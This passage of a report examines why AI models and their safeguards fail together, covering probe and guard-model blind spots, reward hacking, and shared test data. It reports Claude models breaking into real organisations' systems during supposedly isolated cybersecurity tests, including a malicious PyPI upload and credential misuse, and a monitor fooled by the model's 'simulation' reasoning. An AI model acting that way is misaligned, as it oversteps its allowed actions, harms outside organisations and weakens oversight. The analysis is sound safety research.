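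Both patterns appear in recent tests of *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state while it processes a prompt. Probes are attractive as safeguards because they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes and prompted language models as detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested them on short prompts and on very long ones, in which the harmful request sat before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. Here are the miss rates for five of the detectors:

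| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |

On short attacks the five detectors perform almost equally well, but on long ones their miss rates range from about 1% to 88%. Suppose a developer had used the plain attention probe and Flash Lite together. Multiplying their miss rates on short attacks gives a predicted joint miss rate of 1.1%. On long attacks the probe catches 12.1% and Flash Lite catches 44.6%, so together they catch at most 56.7% and at least 43% get past both, regardless of how their misses are correlated.

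The table also shows that Kramár and colleagues could fix the weakness once they knew about it. Training on long prompts removed it but made training 22 times as expensive, while the probe found by automated search handled long prompts well after training only on short ones. Neither fix helped much against attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. Even the probe trained on long prompts missed 35% of them.

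### What the detectors learn

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined why probes fail on new data. They trained probes on seven language models to separate harmless instructions from one of two collections of harmful questions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out questions from the same sources. On two other collections of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 43%, and probes on larger models did no better.

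Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by rewriting harmful requests so that only the dangerous content changed, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes recognised the rewritten requests as harmless only 8% to 37% of the time. When the researchers rephrased these harmless requests so that they no longer shared the form of the harmful ones, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes had evidently relied on the requests' wording. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, which suggests that a classifier could pass the familiar test without recognising harm.

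These probes were trained on only one collection of harmful questions, whereas a commercial safeguard learns from many. Detectors that Fomin trained on many datasets lost much less performance on a dataset left out of training. But their pooled AUC still fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models, and standard methods for making classifiers more general did not close the gap. The cause of the gap is not settled. *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up study (David and Fomin, 2026), reports that the earlier analysis found the gap was not explained by detectors learning to recognise datasets instead of attacks, although this was possible in principle because a classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

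In the follow-up, David and Fomin found a simple partial remedy. They added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC on left-out datasets by 3.8 points for one model, 3.2 for another and 0.6 for a third that was already near the maximum. Asking the model to sort messages into the meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking whether they were malicious.

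### Kinds of failure that training left out

A dataset left out of training usually contains familiar kinds of attack in a new form. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the safeguard meets kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training. Released guard models were trained on so much safety data that researchers can hardly find a kind of failure it doesn't cover, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on data that excluded seven known kinds of failure. They set the alarm threshold so that each model flagged 1% of familiar, harmless conversations.

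The guard model they report in most detail caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. Its results on the excluded kinds varied widely:

- It caught 83% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, and about half of those with extreme flattery or successful jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
- It caught 37% of conversations in which the assistant schemed to avoid detection.
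- It caught less than 3% of those in which the assistant deceived the user about its use of software tools, and none of the 1,998 in which it wrote insecure code.

The average over the seven kinds is 31%. (Feng and colleagues report an average of 39% because they also count the familiar set.) Raising the alarm if any of five guard models gave a high enough score did not help, because the models' scores were highly correlated. The average fell slightly, to 29%.

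Training on more kinds of failure had limited benefit. For each of the seven kinds, Feng and colleagues added the other six to the training data and tested on the one left out. To allow for similarities between the kinds, they compared the result with the failures caught by at least one of several separate guard models, each trained on one added kind. Training on all six together was clearly better when the kind left out was scheming or hidden use of tools, but made little difference for most of the others.

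Safeguards that do not learn from data can have the same problem. The rule engine in Yang's study of agent actions missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a collection that its developers had used to find and patch gaps. It missed 52.9% in a collection from domains that the rules did not target, although nobody had designed those actions to evade it. Yang also provides rare evidence on whether two safeguards fail together. Over three pooled collections, the errors of the rule engine and a language model judge were almost uncorrelated, with a median φ of 0.014. On a collection from outside the project, where every safeguard missed most cases, the errors of the same kind of pair were about midway between independence and complete overlap, before any adjustment for the difficulty of the cases. A developer who had measured φ only on the pooled collections would have expected far less overlap.

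A safeguard can perform nearly as well on new data as on familiar data. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports that a classifier for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment had an AUC of 0.94 on familiar data and 0.91 and 0.89 on two public datasets. A guard's errors can also be predictable enough to catch. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained or prompted other models to recognise when a guard had made a mistake. Of three methods that supplied examples in the prompt, two improved accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets not used in training.

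Most of these studies tested safeguards on collected or generated cases, not on failures of the system each safeguard would protect. They show that a safeguard's miss rate can rise steeply on unfamiliar inputs, but joint failures rise as steeply only if the system is also weak on those inputs.

### Hard for the system, easy for the safeguard

Some safeguards are most effective on the inputs where the system is weakest. In the two-class example, if the safeguard flagged every unusual input, the joint failure rate in use would be one in a million, as the test set indicated, even though the system would still fail on half of the unusual inputs.

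*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard for self-driving software that can only slow the car down. On familiar simulated scenes, the guard lowered the driving model's success rate by 1.0 point because it sometimes braked unnecessarily. On unfamiliar scenes, it raised the success rate by 10.6 points. A familiar test set would have misled the developer here too, but in the opposite direction, by making a useful safeguard look slightly harmful.

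For language models, the closest equivalent is a novelty detector, which flags conversations that differ from the training data, whether or not they look harmful. Feng and colleagues built one that uses the guard model's internal state to measure how far each conversation is from the typical harmless one. Adding it to the guard model raised the average catch rate on the seven excluded kinds from 31% to 38%. A second detector, which measured how surprising the text was to a language model, brought the average to 39%.

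Adding the first detector also caused false alarms. The safeguard then flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the average catch rate. This fix is easy, but it presumably also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar to the detector, so catching them would depend on the guard model.

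Novelty detection also did little for the kinds of failure that the guard model almost never caught. Adding the first detector raised the catch rate for insecure code only from 0% to 1.8%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state can lose distinctions that did not matter during its training. A detector that reads the guard model's internal state cannot flag a difference missing from that state, so the detector and the guard model can miss the same conversation for the same reason.

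## Shared data and shared assumptions as common causes

Developers often use one collection of examples for several purposes. If testers find a new kind of harmful request, developers can use the same examples to train the model to refuse it and the filter to detect it. This saves money, but if the collection lacks some kind of request, neither component is trained on it, and both are likely to handle it badly. Reliability engineers have calculated the size of this effect for programs that share a set of tests.

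### Debugging two programs with the same tests

Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that change during testing. Each program goes through a *test suite*, a list of test inputs, and its programmers fix the faults that the tests expose. Popov and Littlewood assumed that the testers notice every failure and that every repair removes the fault without adding new ones.

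The testers could have drawn many different suites, so the model treats the suite as random. For an input x and a suite t, let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a program still fails on x after testing with t. The average of ξ over all possible suites is ζ(x), the difficulty that remains after testing. If each program has its own, separately drawn suite, then

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)²

and the programs still fail independently on any fixed input. If both programs go through one suite T, then

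P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var[ξ(x, T)]

The variance arises as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, except that the average is over suites instead of inputs. The extra term is zero only if every possible suite would leave x equally difficult, a condition Popov and Littlewood call unrealistic. Averaged over all inputs, this term adds to the variance that Eckhardt and Lee found.

For example, suppose that 20% of programs fail on a certain input before testing, all because of the same kind of fault, and that a suite has a 90% chance of containing a test that exposes it. The table gives the failure probabilities on that one input:

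| | Each program fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| A separate suite for each program | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| One suite for both programs | 2% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Two suites, both run on both programs | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 0.04% |

Joint failures are ten times as common when the two programs share a test suite as when each has its own, although each program is equally reliable in both cases. The shared suite lacks the necessary test one time in ten, and then both programs fail as often as they did before testing. The factor of ten here is the reciprocal of the chance that a suite misses the fault, so a better suite makes it larger. If a suite had a 99% chance of exposing the fault, the factor would be 100.

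The last row of the table shows why sharing tests may still be the right decision. If tests take a lot of effort to write but little to run, a developer who has two suites can run both on each program. Under the model's assumptions this can't make joint failures more likely, because it removes every fault from each program that one suite would have removed, and perhaps others. Popov and Littlewood expect the longer shared test to produce a more reliable pair unless the second suite finds nothing new. In this example the pair is only as reliable as it would be with separate suites, because either way a joint failure requires both suites to lack the necessary test. If running tests takes most of the effort, so that each program can go through only one suite, separate suites are better.

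Pooling the tests makes the independence prediction much worse. With separate suites, multiplying the two failure rates gives the correct joint failure rate for this input. Pooling leaves the joint failure rate unchanged, but the prediction becomes 100 times too low because each program looks ten times more reliable.

### Testing by comparing outputs

When testers have no independent way to know the right answer, they can run two programs on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ, a method called back-to-back testing. The outputs differ if only one program is wrong or if both are wrong in different ways, so programmers can find and fix the fault. But if both programs give the same wrong answer, the outputs match and the testers don't investigate.

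In Popov and Littlewood's worst case, all joint failures are of this last kind. The testers then find only faults that the pair already tolerated because the other program gave the right answer. Fixing such a fault makes one program more reliable but not the pair.

Suppose that two programs each fail on 1% of inputs, both fail on 0.1%, and their joint failures always produce identical outputs. Exhaustive back-to-back testing, which compares the programs' outputs, removes every failure except the joint ones. Both programs then fail on the same 0.1% of inputs, and the error correlation φ has risen from about 0.09 to 1. Assuming independence gives a joint failure rate that is ten times too low before testing and 1,000 times too low after it. If joint failures never produced identical outputs, back-to-back testing would detect failures as well as knowing the right answers would.

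### From programs to models and safeguards

Popov and Littlewood modelled programs, so applying their result to an AI model and its filter is an extension that they did not make. Training on an example doesn't guarantee that a model will handle it correctly, and may make the model worse at something else. The two components also do different jobs, which calls for the version of the formula for different building methods:

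P(both fail on x) = ζA(x)·ζB(x) + Cov[ξA(x, T), ξB(x, T)]

Here T is the shared collection of training examples. The covariance is positive if collections that leave the model weak on x also tend to leave the filter weak on x. This seems likely when x is a kind of attack that only some collections include.

The covariance can also be negative, in which case sharing the collection reduces joint failures. For example, training on more long prompts might help the model with a long request in Swahili, while training on more Swahili might help the filter with the same request. If the collection has a fixed size, adding long prompts may leave less room for Swahili, so a collection that helps one component would help the other less. Popov and Littlewood did not know how often this would happen in real tests.

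A developer might apply comparison testing to a model and its filter by reviewing conversations where they disagree, such as when the model answers a request that the filter flags as harmful. This review can improve both components. In the worst case, however, the model gives a harmful answer and the filter allows it, so the review misses the error.

Popov and Littlewood suggest that other shared influences work the same way as shared tests. If one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and every team receives the same clarification, the programs become more alike. If the clarification is wrong, it puts the same fault into all of them. Similarly, a mistake in a labelling guide could put the same fault into an AI model and its filter when a developer uses the guide to prepare training data for both.

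### Reward models that share their pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, an older experiment with language models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of shared and separate training. They studied *reward models*, which score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers use these scores to train the language model, which may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is called *reward hacking*. Combining several reward models should help if they make different mistakes.

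Eisenstein and colleagues trained five models from scratch on the same collection of web text, varying only the random seed, which determined each model's initial settings and which part of the text it saw. They then gave each model its final training on human preferences (or, for one task, on judgements of factual consistency) in five separate runs, again with different seeds. For each task and model size, this produced 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

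The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of several answers. Models from the same initial training run overrated its choices, while models from other runs rated them significantly lower. Larger models showed the same gap. Checking a reward model's choices with another model from the same initial run therefore gave too favourable a result.

Combining reward models from different initial runs also worked better than combining reward models from the same run. On a summarisation task, answers picked using a single reward model beat the original language model's answers 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models from one initial run, and to 90% with five from different runs.

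But separate initial training did not remove all the shared mistakes. After an assistant was trained against the combined scores of a group of reward models, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the group favored these habits, so averaging their scores did not correct them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the language model towards unfamiliar kinds of answer, where all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same way.

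An evaluator can also miss the same failures as the components it evaluates. The researchers first judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They found more reward hacking when they used a different language model that had not seen those data.

These reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have today, and they were copies of one kind of component rather than a system and its safeguard. In later designs, the members of a group often share more, to save computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several such designs, including groups of reward models that share one large network and each have a small output layer of their own. Eisenstein and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that such members make very different mistakes.

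### Safeguards trained on text from other models

Many developers now have language models write the training data for their safeguards. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes generator models that use the definition of a risk to write pairs of examples, one risky and one harmless but similarly worded. These pairs should discourage the safeguard from relying on wording, the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in probes. They don't help with risks that nobody defined or that the generator writes about in only a few ways.

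Safeguards trained on generated data can perform well on benchmarks. *BARRED* (2026) presents small safeguards trained entirely on data generated from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. They were more accurate than both specialised safeguards and much larger general models, even though such data often has limited variety and unreliable labels. *UniGuard* (2026) presents another safeguard, trained on generated conversations, and warns that these may reflect the biases of the source data, the generator and the failure types named in the generator's instructions. This warning is not a measured result, and high benchmark accuracy does not show whether a safeguard's remaining misses coincide with the AI system's failures.

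The risk is greatest when the system has learned from the same generator or a closely related one. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports a related effect in language models that judge other models' answers. The judges favoured models trained on text from the judge itself, from a model in the same line of descent, or from another model in the same family. A safeguard with this bias might be too lenient towards the system it checks. The experiments suggest this kind of joint failure but don't demonstrate it, because they measured which answers the judges preferred, not how many harmful answers the judges missed.

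### Ariane 5 flight 501

Components can also fail together because their builders relied on the same false assumption. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two units with identical hardware and software for measuring its position and movement, one active and one in reserve. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

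Both units had tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where the number had always fit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, but engineers had kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement.

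Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that might cause it. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed its value was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the tests of the units did not include it.

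A simulation of the whole flight could still have exposed the error. Engineers ran many such simulations with Ariane 5's trajectory, but they replaced the two real units with software models, partly because the units had already passed their own tests. The board accepted the reasons as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units for the new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

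The failure was fatal because of a second assumption in the specification, which required a unit to shut down after any software error. The board traced this rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, for which switching to a reserve unit makes sense. Unlike the software copies in the Tandem computers, the two Ariane units were measuring the same flight, so they reached the same internal state almost simultaneously. A different design for the second unit might have prevented the accident, but another team working from the same specification would also have lacked the trajectory data.

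### Break-ins during supposedly isolated tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

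Anthropic had turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, which it describes as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Harm followed when that layer failed and the model also failed to hold back.

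The evaluators wrongly believed that the environment was isolated, so they thought it safe to run the models without the usual safeguards, and they told the models in the prompt that it was isolated. This false belief at first seems to explain both failures, and in July Anthropic mainly blamed the models' behaviour on it. Anthropic partly withdrew that explanation in its September study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

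The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation in three ways:

- Researchers showed the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions.
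- They replayed the moment before the model committed itself to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before.
- They added an explicit statement that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet. The model then never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

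An unambiguous correction stopped the original attack, so the false premise contributed to it. But Mythos 5 also continued despite strong evidence against the premise, which Anthropic attributes to biased reasoning and recklessness.

The behaviour of two of the other models did not depend on believing they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays, adding a domain registration record that pointed to a long-established business made no real difference, while a direct note from the operator forbidding access stopped the attack every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning steps treated the targets as part of the exercise. It had tried to abandon the task, but a faulty setup prevented it.

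All four incidents are consistent with a broader assumption that anything the model could reach was part of the exercise. Containment relied on the same assumption, so one error weakened both the safeguard and the models' restraint. This assumption was not the only cause, however. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

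The premise could also have misled a third layer, the monitor. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the incident with an unreleased research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm.

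Training may have encouraged the models to assume that their surroundings were simulated, because Anthropic trains them largely in simulated environments, where this assumption is correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by noting that the website or application was fake. Pre-release tests are usually simulations too, so they can't easily show what a model does when it makes the same assumption about a real system.

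Anthropic met this difficulty when it simulated the incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rates are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the newer models would mistake a real system for a simulated one. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the original incidents.

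Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to express limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. The claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false when containment fails, so both protections are lost at once. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies even if someone has left the connection open.

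## How a safeguard's coverage changes when the system it checks changes

A filter's coverage is the share of an AI model's failures that it stops, so coverage depends on which failures the model produces. Developers often retrain a model without updating its filter. Retraining changes the model's failures, and the same filter may then stop a much smaller share of them.

### Coverage belongs to the pair

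Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, analysed designs in which a *primary* does the work and a *checker* looks for errors in the results. The reliability of such a design is no easier to predict than that of N-version programming. They noted that engineers nevertheless argued over N-version programming but accepted checkers as obvious good practice, because a checker is usually simpler than the primary and does a different job. The checker receives each input together with the primary's answer. Two primaries can give different wrong answers to the same inputs, so the checker faces different cases with each of them. Popov and Strigini concluded that coverage "cannot even be defined without assuming a primary" or a population of primaries.

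To see how this works, sort the system's failures into kinds:

Coverage = Σ (share of the system's failures that are of kind i) × (share of kind i that the safeguard stops)

Retraining the system changes the first factor even if the second stays the same. Suppose that a filter stops 95% of an assistant's blatant failures and 20% of its subtle ones. The table compares the old assistant with two possible updates, counting failures per 10,000 inputs:

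| | Old version | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant failures | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle failures | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| All failures | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Coverage | 80% | 45% | 39% |
| Failures that reach users | 20 | 16.5 | 24.5 |

Update 1 removes 70% of the assistant's failures, but the number that reach users falls by less than 20%. A developer who still assumed 80% coverage would expect six failures to reach users. Update 2 also makes the assistant much safer on its own, but more failures reach users than before.

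Popov and Strigini describe how a repair can increase undetected failures by removing a fault whose failures the checker caught and introducing one whose failures it misses. An improvement is certain to help only if the new version correctly handles everything the old one did and its remaining wrong answers are no harder to catch. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on many inputs at once, so a developer can rarely show that both conditions hold.

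Evaluators can also misestimate coverage by weighting it by traffic instead of by failures. Suppose that 90% of inputs are routine, the system fails on 0.1% of them, and the filter stops 99% of those failures. On the other 10% of inputs, the system fails 5% of the time and the filter stops half of the failures. Weighting the two coverage figures by their share of traffic gives 94%. But about 85% of the failures occur on the unusual inputs, so the true coverage is 57%, and about seven times as many failures get through as the evaluator expects. Popov and Strigini point out that the error can go in either direction, so the traffic-weighted figure doesn't bound the true coverage.

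Engineers sometimes measure coverage by planting faults in the primary and counting how many the checker catches, instead of waiting for real failures. Popov and Strigini accept this method for faults caused by cosmic rays. Engineers can expose a computer to stronger radiation of the same mix, which produces the same kinds of fault more often, so the measured coverage should also apply in normal use. But planted software mistakes may have little in common with real ones, so even a ranking of products based on them can be wrong. A standard library of bad outputs has the same weakness when developers use it to test a filter.

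### A driving controller and its monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) demonstrated the effect in simulated driving. The controller was a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. The monitor was conventional software that tracked obstacles ahead using lidar, a laser sensor separate from the controller's own sensors, and braked when a crash was likely. Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five stages of training and used the same monitor with each version.

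The researchers tested every controller in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trips with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and avoided the crash by luck.

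Taken alone, the controllers from stages 2 and 5 were the safest of the five. In this table, each cell gives the result for stage 2 and then for stage 5:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
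| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, the later controller was safer than the earlier one when neither had the monitor, but less safe when both did. The contrast was greatest in traffic with twice as many vehicles, where the later controller crashed 26% less often without the monitor and 18% more often with it. The later controller had 41% fewer crashes that the monitor could prevent, but 18% more that the monitor could not.

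Averaged over the four kinds of traffic, the car with the later controller and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. A developer who assumed coverage had stayed at its stage 2 level would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

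The stage 5 controller was safer than the stage 1 controller both with and without the monitor, and the monitor prevented crashes at every stage. Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment proves that more training can make a monitored car less safe, but not that this is common. They recommend repeating the training to find out how often coverage falls. Their car was also far from ready for the road, since even the stage 5 controller crashed every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. The experiment left out accidents that a monitor might cause, for instance by braking so hard that another car hits the vehicle from behind.

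No direct replication appears to have been published since. A related study, *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), examined a safety shield that relies on a formula for braking distance. When the researchers changed the vehicle's properties without updating the shield, collisions occurred, mainly when mass was high and braking force was low. Updating the formula eliminated the collisions across the range they tested, although the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. The researchers could update the formula because they knew which numbers had changed, knowledge that a developer who retrains a neural network doesn't have.

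### Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The closest evidence from language models comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then asked each model to judge all the models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Nearly every judge detected a smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

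At those rates, the stronger model would have to make less than 39% as many mistakes as the weaker one for fewer of its wrong answers to get past the judge. In another test, a larger model was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than a smaller one from the same family, but its lead fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the pattern arises because weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can easily notice, whereas a stronger model may make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Even GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at judging strong models' answers. These experiments compared different models, not successive versions of one model. The Qwen judge may also have been lenient towards another Qwen model, but judges from other families showed the same trend.

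How hard a model's answers are to check also depends on the checker. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often guard models changed their verdict on an answer when the conversation also included retrieved documents. Among eight models that wrote answers, Google's gemma-7b-it caused the fewest changed verdicts for two versions of Llama Guard but the most for GPT-oss-20B. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a checker's misses on the errors of the model it will check, not on synthetic errors or those of other models.

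### Redrawing until the filter passes an answer

Even if the model does not change, a safeguard can also affect which failures reach users. When a filter blocks an answer, the product may keep generating new ones until one passes. If the model cannot produce a good answer to the request, this loop ends only when the filter mistakenly passes a bad answer or the product stops retrying.

Suppose that every answer to a request is bad and each has a 2% chance of passing the filter. The chance that the filter blocks 20 answers in a row is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so a bad answer reaches the user 33% of the time. If some of the answers are good and the filter always passes those, the risk is lower:

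| Share of answers that are bad | Bad answer reaches user, one draw | Bad answer reaches user, up to 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 14% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 30% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 33% |

Redrawing does little harm when the model often produces a good answer, but it greatly increases the risk when good answers are rare. The filter stops 98% of bad answers in every row, so a test that scores one answer at a time cannot detect the difference. Limiting the product to three draws would reduce the 33% to about 6%.

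The calculation assumes that the filter has the same 2% chance of missing each bad answer. If it instead missed every bad answer to 2% of requests and none to the others, redrawing would not increase the risk. With an average miss rate of 2%, the highest possible risk is 33%. Attackers can create the same problem by repeating a request until a bad answer gets through.

Redrawing is also common in programming and mathematics, where developers draw many solutions and keep those that pass a check. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of this method, warned that software tests can pass incorrect programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a theoretical result that an imperfect checker limits the accuracy developers can reach by drawing more answers. That limit depends on how the checker performs at its strictest settings, and developers cannot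 predict it from tests with few draws.

### Training a model to pass the check

Training can have a similar effect and make it permanent. In the method that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model produces several answers to a problem, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, training makes similar wrong answers more likely too. The checker can then miss a larger share of the model's remaining failures.

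Gupta and Joshi found that the result depends less on how often the checker makes mistakes than on whether the model can learn to exploit them. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. But if the checker reliably accepts some recognisable kind of wrong answer, reward hacking can make the model's real performance stall or collapse while its scores keep rising.

Gupta and Joshi report a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which judges scored medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Gupta and Joshi caution that this is one of several results based on a single random seed or a single pair of model and judge. In another study they cite, tests that accepted some incorrect programs did not accept more of them over 800 training steps.

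One recommendation is to measure a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. This is especially important if developers train a model against the same filter that will later protect users, because the filter's coverage may fall during training even though the filter has not changed. Protecting users with a separate filter that was kept out of training should avoid this effect, though the two filters may still miss the same failures for other reasons.

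### When people rely on a safeguard

People can also change their behaviour in response to a safeguard. In breast screening, specialists called readers examine X-ray images and decide which patients to recall for further tests. Some use a computer aid that marks suspicious areas they might overlook. Here the reader corresponds to the system being checked, and the aid is a safeguard against missed cancers.

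Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what readers do when the aid is wrong. They gave 20 readers 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately chose many cancers that the aid had missed. The readers recalled surprisingly few of the cancers, so the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the aid:

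| Aid's marks | Number of cancers | Recalled with the aid | Recalled without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Only in other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| None | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Readers without the aid missed 54% of the nine cancers it left unmarked, but readers with the aid missed 79%. Testing the readers and the aid separately would therefore have given a joint failure rate that was too low, even on the same images. The exact formula for joint failures gives the rate in use only if the evaluator records the reader's and the aid's failures while they are working together.

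Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as a sign that a patient was healthy. The aid placed about two marks on an average case, so a case with none could look reassuring. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the aid had not marked it. A person who reviews an AI agent's actions after an automatic monitor has approved them could make the same mistake.

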